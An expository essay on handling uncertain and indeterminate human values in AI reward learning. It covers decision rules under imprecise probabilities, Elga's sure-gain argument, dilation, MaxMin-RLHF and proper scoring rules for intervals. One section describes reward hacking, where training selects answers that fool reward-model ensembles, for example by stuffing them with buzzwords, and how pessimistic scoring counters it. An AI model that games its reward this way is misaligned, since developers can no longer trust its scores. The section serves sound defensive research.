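This approach separates estimation error from disagreement between utility functions, which an interval around a single function combines. Each learned function has its own error bar, which shrinks as choices accumulate, but the disagreement between the functions doesn't shrink. In the earlier career example, one function put law a point above music and the other put it a point below. More data would make the model surer of both figures. If the same person had to pick one career each time and did so at random, a model with a single function would become increasingly certain that the person valued law and music equally.

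The model assumes that no two options are exactly equal, so its inferences would be wrong for someone who keeps two answers because they are equally good.

The published tests are far below the scale of language models. For each function, the basic method stores a number for every pair of options, which comes to ten billion numbers for 100,000 answers, although approximations can reduce this. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, warn that the computation can also grow very steeply with the number of options in each choice, and they leave RLHF outside their scope. They note that other kinds of model could use the same formulas. For instance, a reward model could output several scores and learn from response sets. But an earlier neural network of this kind did much worse than the Gaussian processes in ten simulated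 tests, because it often failed to fit the choices it was trained on.

Even large models can work with sets of probabilities. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses several LoRA adapters on one language model to give each candidate answer a lower and an upper probability. However, that range represents uncertainty about which answer the evidence supports, not about what people value.

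### What would it take to cover value indeterminacy?

The table applies these methods to the three groups of annotators from the start, assuming that each method works as intended.

| | 1,000 people, sure and split | Two people, split | 1,000 people who cannot rank the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble or Bayesian head: score difference | narrow, around zero | wide | narrow, around zero |
| Conformal set for one more person's pick | A or B | A or B | A or B |
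| Credal set for the share who pick A | narrow, around 50% | wide | narrow, around 50% |
| Several utility functions per person, learned from response sets | each person's functions agree | too little data | each person's functions disagree |

Only the last method separates people who hold firm views from people who can't rank the answers, and it needs different data to do so. Annotators would have to be free to keep both answers, and each would have to judge enough pairs for the model to learn about that person. The system would also need to report the error bar on each function separately from the disagreement between functions, to show which part more data could remove.

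Conformal prediction could then test whether the reported intervals are wide enough. Suppose a developer has 99 pairs of answers that annotators left unranked, and the model gives an interval for the difference in value between the two answers in each pair. For each pair, the developer measures how much wider the interval would have to be to include zero. Widening every new interval by the 90th smallest of these amounts guarantees that, on average, the intervals will include zero for at least 90% of the pairs that similar annotators would leave unranked. The developer must also check how often the widened intervals include zero for pairs with a clear winner, because very wide intervals would include zero for almost any pair. Guerdan and colleagues needed only about 100 items rated in both formats for their correction, so collecting this much data seems feasible.

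The guarantee would cover only whether an interval includes zero. Annotators who leave a pair unranked don't say how much better one answer could be than the other, so no one can tell from their choices whether an interval should run from −1 to 1 or from −3 to 3.

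## How should a system act when its value estimates are intervals?

A system with well-calibrated intervals still has to give an answer. The choice is easy if one option's interval lies entirely above the others, but contested options usually have overlapping intervals. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for these cases, which can lead to different choices from the same intervals.

Suppose two value functions score three answers as follows. The functions could belong to two groups of people, or to one person with incomplete preferences.

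| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Interval | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 to 8 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 2 to 8 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | exactly 4 | 4 |

Nothing determines how much weight each function deserves, so the system has to consider every weight w from 0 to 1 on function 1, with the remaining 1 − w on function 2. A is then worth 2 + 6w, B is worth 8 − 6w, and C is always worth 4.

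### Five decision rules

The worst-case rule, which statisticians call gamma-maximin, picks the option with the highest minimum. A and B could each be worth as little as 2, so the rule picks C.

Interval dominance rules out an option only if its whole interval lies below another option's. C's value of 4 falls inside the intervals for A and B, so none of the three is ruled out. An answer that scored 3 and 1 would be ruled out, because even its higher score is below C's value.

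Maximality compares options in pairs and rules one out if another beats it under every weighting. A beats C only when w is above 1/3, B beats C only when w is below 2/3, and A and B each beat the other under some weightings, so maximality again rules out none of the three. It is still stricter than interval dominance, because it can rule out an option whose interval overlaps with all the others, such as an answer that scored 7 and 1.

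E-admissibility, the core of Levi's decision theory, permits an option only if it ranks first under at least one weighting. A ranks first when w is at least 1/2, and B when w is at most 1/2. The better of the two is always worth at least 5, so C never ranks first and the rule excludes it.

Averaging over the set replaces all the weightings with one. With equal weights, A and B tie at 5 and C comes last. As in the career example, a small improvement to A would break the tie, while maximality and E-admissibility would still permit B.

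The table shows what each rule permits, and how that changes if the system can also toss a fair coin between A and B, or if it has reason to keep w between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Rule | A, B and C | With a coin toss as a fourth option | A, B and C, with w from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | C | the toss | A or B |
| Interval dominance | A, B or C | A, B or the toss | A or B |
| Maximality | A, B or C | A, B or the toss | A or B |
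| E-admissibility | A or B | A, B or the toss | A or B |
| Equal weights | A or B | A, B or the toss | A or B |

The toss is worth 5 under both functions, so it beats C whatever the weights. A system therefore has reason to choose C only if it can't randomise. Narrowing the range of weights also rules out C, because A and B are then each worth at least 4.4.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that interval dominance keeps every maximal option. The worst-case choice is always maximal, but it need not be E-admissible. In one of the paper's examples, a coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads, and someone can choose among six bets. Interval dominance leaves five of them, maximality four and E-admissibility three. E-admissibility excludes the bet that the worst-case rule picks,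 which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. As with C, a random choice between two of the other bets would be better, with an expected payoff of 2.4 either way.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. For 16 answers, interval dominance requires computing 32 bounds and maximality requires 240. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter, because it takes little computation and removes only answers that the stricter rules would also exclude.

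The worst-case rule and the equal-weight average depend on how the functions' scales compare. If we multiply function 2's scores by ten, the minimums become 8 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, so the worst-case rule switches to A. Equal weights now favour B, with an average of 41. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options as before, because the system was already considering every weighting. A developer who can't justify a common scale for two groups therefore has no good reason to trust either the worst-case rule or an average.

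Averaging also can't explain some common choices between bets. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. The worst-case rule explains both choices. The chance of red is 1/3, while the chance of blue could be 0. The chance of "not red" is 2/3, while the chance of "not blue" could be as low as 1/3.

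### Indecision

Maximality and E-admissibility often leave several options, and critics argue that this leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that supporters of sets wanted to represent options that can't be ranked, so this result is partly what they intended. That is a good defence of the sets as a description, but it doesn't explain how to choose among the remaining options.

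The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* defends maximality and suggests using other reasons to choose among the remaining options. Its example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. Someone may find the arguments too hard to weigh and remain undecided even after an open letter supporting a pause gains another 6,000 signatures. They can still act on other moral grounds, such as a duty to avoid certain kinds of harm. Similarly, a chatbot could follow the user's stated wishes or leave the choice to a person. Herlitz's objection to two-step choice, described earlier, applies here because a second step can make the result depend on which other options are available.

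A more damaging criticism is that the permissive rules depend only on whether some weighting favours an option. Suppose w could range from 0.49 to 0.9. A is better than B under nearly all of these weightings, by up to 4.8 points, while B is never better by more than 0.12. Both rules still permit B, but they would exclude it if the lower limit rose to 0.51. Supporters can reply that someone with reason to think the middle weightings more plausible should narrow the set. But this makes the result depend heavily on exactly where the set ends, and few people could defend 0.49 over 0.51.

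### Passing up a sure gain

*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the best-known argument against acting on sets. In its example, someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%, and knows they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The first bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever the weather.

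The first bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will accept at least one. But for someone who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80%, the first bet's expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50 and the second's from −$7.50 to $10. A permissive rule lets that person refuse both bets and miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that, and concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

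He rejects several ways to save the range. Someone could bet as if the chance were the midpoint, 45%. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to them, which is just as arbitrary as an exact probability. Or refusing the first bet could narrow their range to between 60% and 80%, so that they would accept the second. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make people more confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

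Rules that take past choices into account avoid both problems. For example, someone who refuses the first bet could plan to accept the second. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. The second bet offers her the same possible gains and losses whether she refused the first or was never offered it. He argues that since nothing she cares about differs, rationality can't require her to accept the second bet in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other.

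This objection seems weaker against a rule for AI systems than against a theory of perfect rationality, because a developer chooses a policy before the offers arrive and can compare all four plans: accept both bets, only the first, only the second, or neither. Accepting both yields $5 more than refusing both, whatever the weather, so maximality applied to whole plans excludes refusing both and permits the other three. Comparing plans works only if the developer or the system can foresee the series of choices. Otherwise the system needs a record of its past choices, as in the earlier example of the two programmes that together harmed both groups.

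Other philosophers have defended ranges more directly. Levi accepted that refusing both bets could be rational. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make a reasonable series of decisions, and that a rule may permit someone to refuse both bets. Chandler's reply to Elga, *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, points to a kind of decision rule that forbids refusing both.

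Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against the worst-case rule if the person can predict their own later choices. Someone who has accepted the first bet will accept the second, because it turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. Someone who has refused the first will also refuse the second, because on its own it could lose them money. A person who foresees this is choosing between $5 and nothing, so they accept both. But Elga adds that the rule, oddly, sometimes requires people to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

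### Learning something can widen an interval

This can happen because new information sometimes widens a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives an example. A friend picks a claim, X, about which you know nothing. The friend writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands with "X" facing up.

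Before you looked, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin shows heads if X is true and tails if it is false, so heads is as likely as X. Since you know nothing about X, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would have been just as wide if "not X" had landed facing up.

White considers this a defect, because you knew in advance that your range would be 0 to 1, so you arguably should have started with that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the range leaves out part of your belief. Heads is as likely as X if "X" faces up, and as likely as X's being false if "not X" faces up, so these are different states of belief even though they have the same range. Dilation is also unsurprising in a group, since people with different opinions about X would all start at 1/2 for heads and disagree once they saw the coin, without anyone having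 reasoned badly.

That answers the complaint about consistency but leaves a practical problem. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays 10 if the coin landed heads, and can swap it for a certain 4. Before looking, the ticket is worth 5, so you should keep it. After looking, it is worth between 0 and 10 whichever side you see, so under the worst-case rule you should swap. Someone who followed this rule would therefore pay up to 1 not to look, even though free information normally can't make a decision-maker worse off in expectation.

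A range that starts too wide can also fail to narrow. If someone allows every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis, ordinary evidence never changes that range, because it can't move a probability of exactly 0 or 1. But evidence that favours the hypothesis by 100 to 1 would narrow a range of 1–99% to roughly 50–99.99%.

### From beliefs to values

Elga's argument can also be applied to values. Suppose one change to a chatbot loses 10 points on function 1 and gains 15 on function 2, while another gains 15 on function 1 and loses 10 on function 2. Each change is optional under maximality, so a system may refuse both, although making both would gain 5 points on each function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele count this against Elga. They think a valid argument of this kind would also show that no two goods are incommensurable, which they consider too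 strong a conclusion. Someone who agrees with Regan that hard choices are always cases of ignorance would accept it.

Choices more plausibly narrow the set for values than for beliefs. Wearing a raincoat gives no evidence of rain. But if Chang is right, a person who commits to a musical career can give that career new value. In that case, Elga's objection to narrowing fails for the person's own choices. It still applies to an AI system that acts for someone else, because the system's arbitrary choices are no evidence of what that person values.

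Dilation also has a counterpart for values. Before the coin toss between A and B, the toss has an expected value of exactly 5 under both functions. Afterwards, the system has either A or B, each worth between 2 and 8. Under the worst-case rule, it prefers the toss to C beforehand but prefers C to the result afterwards. If it can still swap, it will end up with C every time. To benefit from randomising, it has to commit to keeping the result.

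Indecision is a bigger problem for values because more evidence may not resolve it. Groups also lack the common scale that money provides in Elga's bets, which is why multiplying one function by ten changed the worst-case choice.

### Pessimism in reward learning

Developers of language models mostly use cautious rules for a different purpose, to prevent reward hacking. Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring answer will then be overrated by about 2.5 points on average.

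Pessimism means lowering an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. Suppose an ensemble of three reward models scores two answers:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer full of buzzwords | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Averaging picks the answer full of buzzwords, and the worst-case rule picks the plain one. The worst-case rule is sensible if the first two models overrate buzzwords, because training would otherwise produce more and more answers full of them.

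*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score in an ensemble in this way. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) relates its method to a different version, which optimizes for the worst-case reward model within a confidence region around the best-fitting one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling.

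Hahami and colleagues derive their formula for a cautious score, described earlier, by imagining an adversary who can replace the developer's probabilities with worse ones. The adversary tries to make the score as low as possible, but changing the probabilities adds a penalty to the score. The penalty is k times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, so a smaller k means more caution. In the earlier example, an answer had an 80% chance of deserving a score of 3 and a 20% chance of deserving −1. With k = 1, the adversary gets the lowest score by raising the chance of −1 to 93%. This lowers the average from 2.2 to −0.73, and adding the penalty of 1.27 gives a cautious score of 0.54.

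The same paper derives a second formula without an adversary, by treating the unknown reward as one more variable to average over. In this version uncertainty raises the score, to 2.78 in the example, so the mathematics alone doesn't justify caution. The case for caution depends on the fact that training selects for answers the reward model overrates.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that the average should be enough if developers already penalise the language model heavily for moving away from its starting point. They consider the worst case appropriate if the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, but it can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are alike. A rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance has to estimate that variance, and with five models the typical error of the estimate is about 71%.

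No rule can correct an error that every member of the ensemble makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that such shared errors occur even when the members have different pretraining. If buzzwords had fooled all three models in the table, the minimum would have been 10.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Such an agent averages over possibilities when it has good reason to give them probabilities, and prepares for the worst when it doesn't. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies a version in which each action has an unknown credal set (a set of probability distributions) and an adversary picks a distribution from that set in every round. Kosoy compares the agent's reward with the most that any strategy could guarantee against this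 adversary, and proves limits on how far one algorithm falls short of that amount.

The theory's update rule deals with dilation by having the agent keep a record of what its plan would have earned in the possibilities that an observation rules out. In the example of the painted coin, suppose the agent plans to keep the ticket whichever side it sees. After seeing "X", it still counts what the ticket would have earned if "not X" had faced up. Keeping the ticket is then worth 5 however likely X is, as it was before the toss. Swapping is worth only 2 in the worst case, where X is certainly true and the agent has given up a winning ticket. The agent therefore keeps the ticket and has no reason to avoid looking.

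In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind for simple repeated choices. In one experiment, the agent chose between two arms, like those of a slot machine. The first paid out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second between 40% and 80%. These probabilities could change in every round, so past results didn't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed at least a 40% chance of a reward. The Bayesian agents could do worse, but only because the researchers had made each of them certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that treated all the permitted combinations as equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

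In a second, more informative experiment, agents had to learn which of two arms paid a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which paid it with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent lost compared with the best possible policy.

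| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution prevented disaster when the Bayesian agent's assumption was badly wrong, but it led to almost 100 times as much regret in mostly safe worlds. In those worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm nearly every time, and an agent that avoids the better arm never learns that it is safe.

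This mattered only when the Bayesian agent's assumption was very wrong. The regret figures imply that each use of the trapped arm lost 9.6 on average in a risky world, compared with a gain of 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid the trapped arm if it put the chance of a risky world above about 4%. The experiments support worst-case reasoning when mistakes are catastrophic and a developer has no basis for even a rough estimate of that chance. The agents were uncertain about their environment but always knew what a reward was worth.

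### When the lowest score belongs to a group of people

The scores in the buzzword example could also come from three groups of equal size, two that really value the second answer at 10 and one that values it at 1. In that case nobody has fooled a reward model, so the high scores are accurate and the system doesn't need to guard against them. The worst-case rule still picks the plain answer, which leaves two thirds of people four points worse off each and the remaining third five points better off.

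The rule also ignores the size of each group. It would make the same choice if only 1% of people scored the second answer at 1, even though that answer would then average 9.91. A small dissatisfied group can therefore block an answer that nearly everyone else much prefers.

A group can also exploit this veto by misreporting its values. In the example of A, B and C, the worst-case rule picks C, which group 1 values at 4. If group 1 falsely reports that it values B at 0 and C at 1, the minimums become 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The rule then picks A, which group 1 actually values at 8. Group 2 could do the same to get B.

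Some researchers still recommend this rule for groups, because the usual alternative can ignore minorities completely. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer groups from the comparison data, learn a reward model for each, and train the language model to raise the expected reward of the worst-off group. In one test, most people wanted film reviews with a positive tone, while a minority wanted short ones. A language model trained on a single reward model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. A review can be both short and positive, so this is a favourable case for protecting the minority.

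The loss is larger when groups want opposite things. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) studies a milder requirement, that every type of person should gain something from using an algorithm. Imposing this requirement usually reduced the highest total welfare the algorithm could achieve, especially when one type dominated the population. But without it, if 99% of people want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the algorithm that maximises total welfare serves only the majority.

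The Pell Grant example shows why the veto can be hard to judge. With the original made-up utilities, the system would mention the grant under either the worst-case rule or the average. If mentioning it were worth 3 to low-income students instead of 10, the system would leave it out under the average but still mention it under the worst-case rule. Many people would consider that fair to the poorer students. Wu and Bodhwani treat the worst-case rule as one of several moral choices, along with weighting groups by size, weighting them equally, seeking consensus and letting users choose. They also want developers to report whether their safety limits suppress some populations more than others.

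The result also depends on whether a system applies the rule to each answer or to its overall behaviour. If it assigns each of A, B and C its lowest score before training, as pessimistic reward learning does, it will learn to write C. *MaxMin-RLHF* instead compares each group's average over everything the language model writes. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is then to write A and B half the time each, which gives each group an average of 5. According to *MPO* (2025), optimising for several groups in this way makes training unstable because the objectives compete, and the extra reward models require more computation.

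Real scores contain both errors and disagreement. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance reflects the reward model's uncertainty. A developer with a separate reward model for each group could first apply pessimism within each group, lowering scores that rest on little data, and then choose between the groups with a different rule. That second rule could limit the veto without ignoring the minority. In the example with the 1% minority, suppose the minority's weight can range from 1% to 10%. The second answer is then worth at least 9.1, so it beats the plain answer under every permitted weighting.

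## Can a system be rewarded for reporting its intervals honestly?

A decision rule's results depend on the intervals it is given. In the example with the 1% minority, the rule could settle the comparison because the minority's weight ranged only from 1% to 10%. If a system reported that the weight could be as high as 50%, the second answer might be worth only 5.5, less than the plain answer's 6, and the comparison would be undecided. Developers train systems by rewarding some outputs more than others, so they need a reward that is highest when the reported interval matches the system's own estimate. Such rewards exist for single probabilities but are much harder to find for intervals.

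### How the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. If a system gives a 60% chance that the next annotator will prefer answer A, its penalty is 0.16 if the annotator does and 0.36 if not.

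Suppose the system really believes that the chance is 60%, but could report any number q. Its expected penalty is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

If a system believes an outcome is 60% likely, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for honestly reporting 60%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, 0.28 for 80% and 0.40 for 100%. A scoring rule is proper if no other report does better on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic loss that developers use to train reward models.

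Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.6 − 0.2q, and the system would do best by reporting 100%.

### Simple scores for intervals

Suppose the system believes the chance is between 50% and 70%, and has no view about where in that range it lies. The Brier score takes one number, so a developer has to extend it to score an interval.

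Scoring the midpoint would give a report of 0–100% the same penalty as a report of exactly 50%, so the width would make no difference. Averaging the squared-error penalties at the two endpoints gives the midpoint's penalty plus the square of half the width. The system could therefore always lower its penalty by reporting only the midpoint (by 0.01 for an interval 20 percentage points wide). Scoring whichever number in the interval turned out best would give a report of 0–100% a perfect score every time.

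Bets have a similar problem. A forecaster could name a price at which they would buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a higher price at which they would sell it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that if the other party already knows the outcome, the only safe prices are 0 for buying and 1 for selling. The forecaster therefore names the widest possible interval, whatever they believe.

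### The impossibility results

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who also devised the Dick and Jane example, proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule with numerical scores is strictly proper for forecasts made up of a lower and an upper probability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove a slightly more general version. They show that the following assumptions can't all be true:

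- A belief can be any interval of probabilities.
- The penalty is a number that depends only on the report and the outcome.
- Similar intervals get similar penalties.
- A forecaster who finds one report acceptable also accepts any report that does at least as well whatever happens.
- An honest forecaster finds only their own belief acceptable.

The underlying problem is that an interval contains two numbers. On a yes-or-no question, each report has one penalty for "yes" and another for "no". If no report is to do at least as well as another under both answers, then of any two reports, the one with the lower penalty for "yes" must have the higher penalty for "no". Every interval must therefore have a different penalty for "yes". But no continuous rule can achieve this, because an interval's two endpoints can vary independently and the penalty is a single number, so some different intervals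 will get the same penalty.

*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) gives a short proof of a related result. The proof assumes that the rule treats precise forecasts in a standard, continuous way, with penalties from 0 to 1, and that penalties for intervals stay within the same limits. It also assumes that no report is dominated, meaning that no other report does at least as well in every case and better in some.

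Suppose such a rule, based on the Brier score, gives the interval 50–70% a penalty of 0.16 if the next annotator picks A. A forecast of exactly 60% gets the same penalty for A, and 0.36 if the annotator picks B. If the interval's penalty for B were below 0.36, the interval would dominate the 60% forecast, and nobody should ever report 60%. If it were above 0.36, the 60% forecast would dominate the interval. The interval's penalty for B must therefore be exactly 0.36, so the two reports get the same penalty whichever option the annotator picks. The same argument works for any interval, because the penalties for precise forecasts run continuously from 0 to 1, so some precise forecast always has the same penalty for A as the interval.

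### Attempts to escape

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that giving up continuity, which looks like the easiest assumption to drop, would require a rule that is discontinuous in every region of possible intervals, however small. A jump between a very narrow interval and a precise number might be reasonable, but a few jumps like that are not enough. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, denies that a single number can measure the accuracy of an interval. A set of numbers might do it better. Schoenfield replies with a second result, which holds however accuracy is represented, but only for intervals centred on 50%. An interval of 30–70% for "yes" implies the same interval for "no", so by symmetry it should be equally accurate whichever is true. The same is true of a forecast of exactly 50%. If either forecast were more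 accurate than the other when the answer was "yes", it would also be more accurate when the answer was "no", and so would dominate the other.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead weaken the demand for honesty, so that a forecaster's own belief must be one of the best reports from their point of view but need not be the only one. They add some modest conditions, such as that if every number in one interval is closer to the truth than every number in another, the first must get a lower penalty. They prove that every remaining rule scores an interval as if it were a single number inside it, such as the midpoint. Under a midpoint rule, a system would get the same score for reporting 50% or 0–100%.

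Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield object in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that standard accuracy-based approaches make it rational to move between precise and imprecise beliefs without new evidence. They develop an alternative in which moving arbitrarily from a precise belief to an imprecise one is always irrational, but the reverse can be rational.

Intervals may still be a good way to represent uncertainty. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think an interval describes the quality of the evidence, which is different from accuracy. Someone who has tossed a coin dozens of times and judged it fair has much better evidence than someone who has never seen it. If the first person reported 50% and the second 0–100%, their reports would express that difference, but no one could tell from the next toss whose evidence was better. But Schoenfield concludes that an interest in accurate beliefs can't explain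 why anyone should have imprecise ones.

### Drawing the rule at random

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, add the person who will use the forecast to the problem, after confirming that it can't be solved without that person. Suppose an honest report must have an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the forecaster's set. A forecaster who is sure the chance is 60% must do at least as well by saying "60%" as by saying "0–100%". A forecaster who considers every probability possible must do at least as well by saying "0–100%" as by saying "60%", even if the chance is 60%. So the two reports must have the same expected score when the chance is 60%. Repeating the argument for other reports leaves only scoring rules that give essentially every report the same score.

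Their solution starts with a decision-maker who uses the reported set to choose an action and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the resulting benefit. The decision-maker also needs a rule for combining the probabilities in the set, such as averaging them or taking the worst case. If the decision-maker announces this rule in advance, the forecaster can apply it to their own set and work out which report pays best. Singh and colleagues prove that an honest report is then at least as good for the forecaster as any other.

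But announcing a single decision rule does not make an honest report strictly better than every other report. If the decision-maker always acts on the midpoint, reports of 50–70%, 40–80% and exactly 60% all lead to the same action and payment. The same problem arises if the decision-maker prepares for the worst case. Under the Brier score, that means acting on the number in the interval closest to 50%, so reports of 60–70% and 60–90% are treated alike. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule that respects unanimity among the members of the set.

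The decision-maker can avoid it by announcing only a probability distribution over rules, and drawing one after receiving the report. Each rule puts a fixed weight λ on the lower endpoint and 1 − λ on the upper one. Suppose λ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the forecaster honestly believes 50–70%. If the forecaster reports an interval whose lower end is off by a and whose upper end is off by b, the expected Brier penalty rises by

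(a² + ab + b²) / 3

This is zero only if both endpoints are honest. The table shows how much each report adds to the expected penalty.

| Report | Decision-maker announces the midpoint rule | Decision-maker draws the weights at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70% (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 60% | 0 | 0.003 |
| 40–80% | 0 | 0.003 |
| 20–100% | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0–100% | 0.010 | 0.063 |

Under the general theorem, honesty is strictly best if every set of weights has some chance of being drawn and the decision-maker's best action is different for every probability. The scheme resembles random dictatorship, the voting rule under which nobody gains by lying, because the decision-maker acts each time on a single probability from the set.

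The second condition is hard to meet. If a chatbot is choosing between two answers, a small change to the reported interval usually won't change which one it chooses. To meet the condition, the decision has to be a matter of degree, such as how much to bet.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster judges each report with the same weights that the decision-maker draws. A forecaster who always judged by the midpoint of their own set would do best by reporting exactly 60%. A language model in training is likely to behave like this forecaster, because training lowers the average penalty on recorded outcomes. If annotators pick A in 60% of similar cases, reporting 50–70% gives an average penalty of about 0.243 with random weights, while reporting exactly 60% gives 0.240. Training would therefore shrink the interval to a point. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for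 future work.

### Asking for every acceptable forecast

Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary scoring rule and ask which single forecasts someone would be willing to give under it. The answer depends on the person's decision rule. Suppose the set contains only the probabilities 50% and 70%, perhaps because two experts disagree. E-admissibility permits only those two forecasts, so the acceptable forecasts reproduce the set. Maximality also permits every forecast between them. The worst-case rule permits only one forecast, which is 50% with the Brier score but about 58% with another strictly proper score that they describe.

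Including mixtures of two experts' views can add opinions that neither expert would accept. In one of the paper's examples, both experts think that two events are independent. One gives them probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 80%. In an equal mixture of these views, the first event has a probability of 50%, which rises to 56% if the second event happens, so the events are no longer independent. A developer who wants to preserve what the experts agree on should therefore prefer E-admissibility.

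This method shows that an ordinary score can, in principle, reveal the whole set of forecasts a system considers acceptable. But the score applies to one forecast at a time, so it doesn't reward the system for listing them all.

### Coverage and the interval score

Conformal methods guarantee coverage, but a reward for coverage alone would be easy to exploit, because an interval that spans the whole scale always contains the outcome. Requiring exactly 90% coverage wouldn't prevent this, because a system could report the full scale nine times out of ten and an interval that almost certainly misses the outcome the other time.

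The interval score adds a penalty for width. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, it is

(u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The multiplier is 2 divided by the permitted miss rate, here 2/0.2 = 10. Suppose the next annotator's rating is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. An interval of 0–100 never misses, but has a penalty of 100 for its width. An interval of 20–80 has a penalty of 60 for width and an average of 40 for misses, which also totals 100. An interval of 10–90 does best, with 80 for width and an average of 10 for misses, a total of 90.

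Raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the penalty for width and cuts the expected penalty for a miss by about 10 times the chance that the rating is higher still. This lowers the expected total as long as that chance is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of a single probability distribution. The score is equivalent to the sum of two of the quantile penalties that Pan and colleagues use to train their reward model.

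This makes the interval score unsuitable for a credal set. If a set contains one distribution with quantiles of 10 and 50 and another with quantiles of 50 and 90, the best report is 10–50 under the first and 50–90 under the second. The forecaster again needs a decision rule to choose between them.

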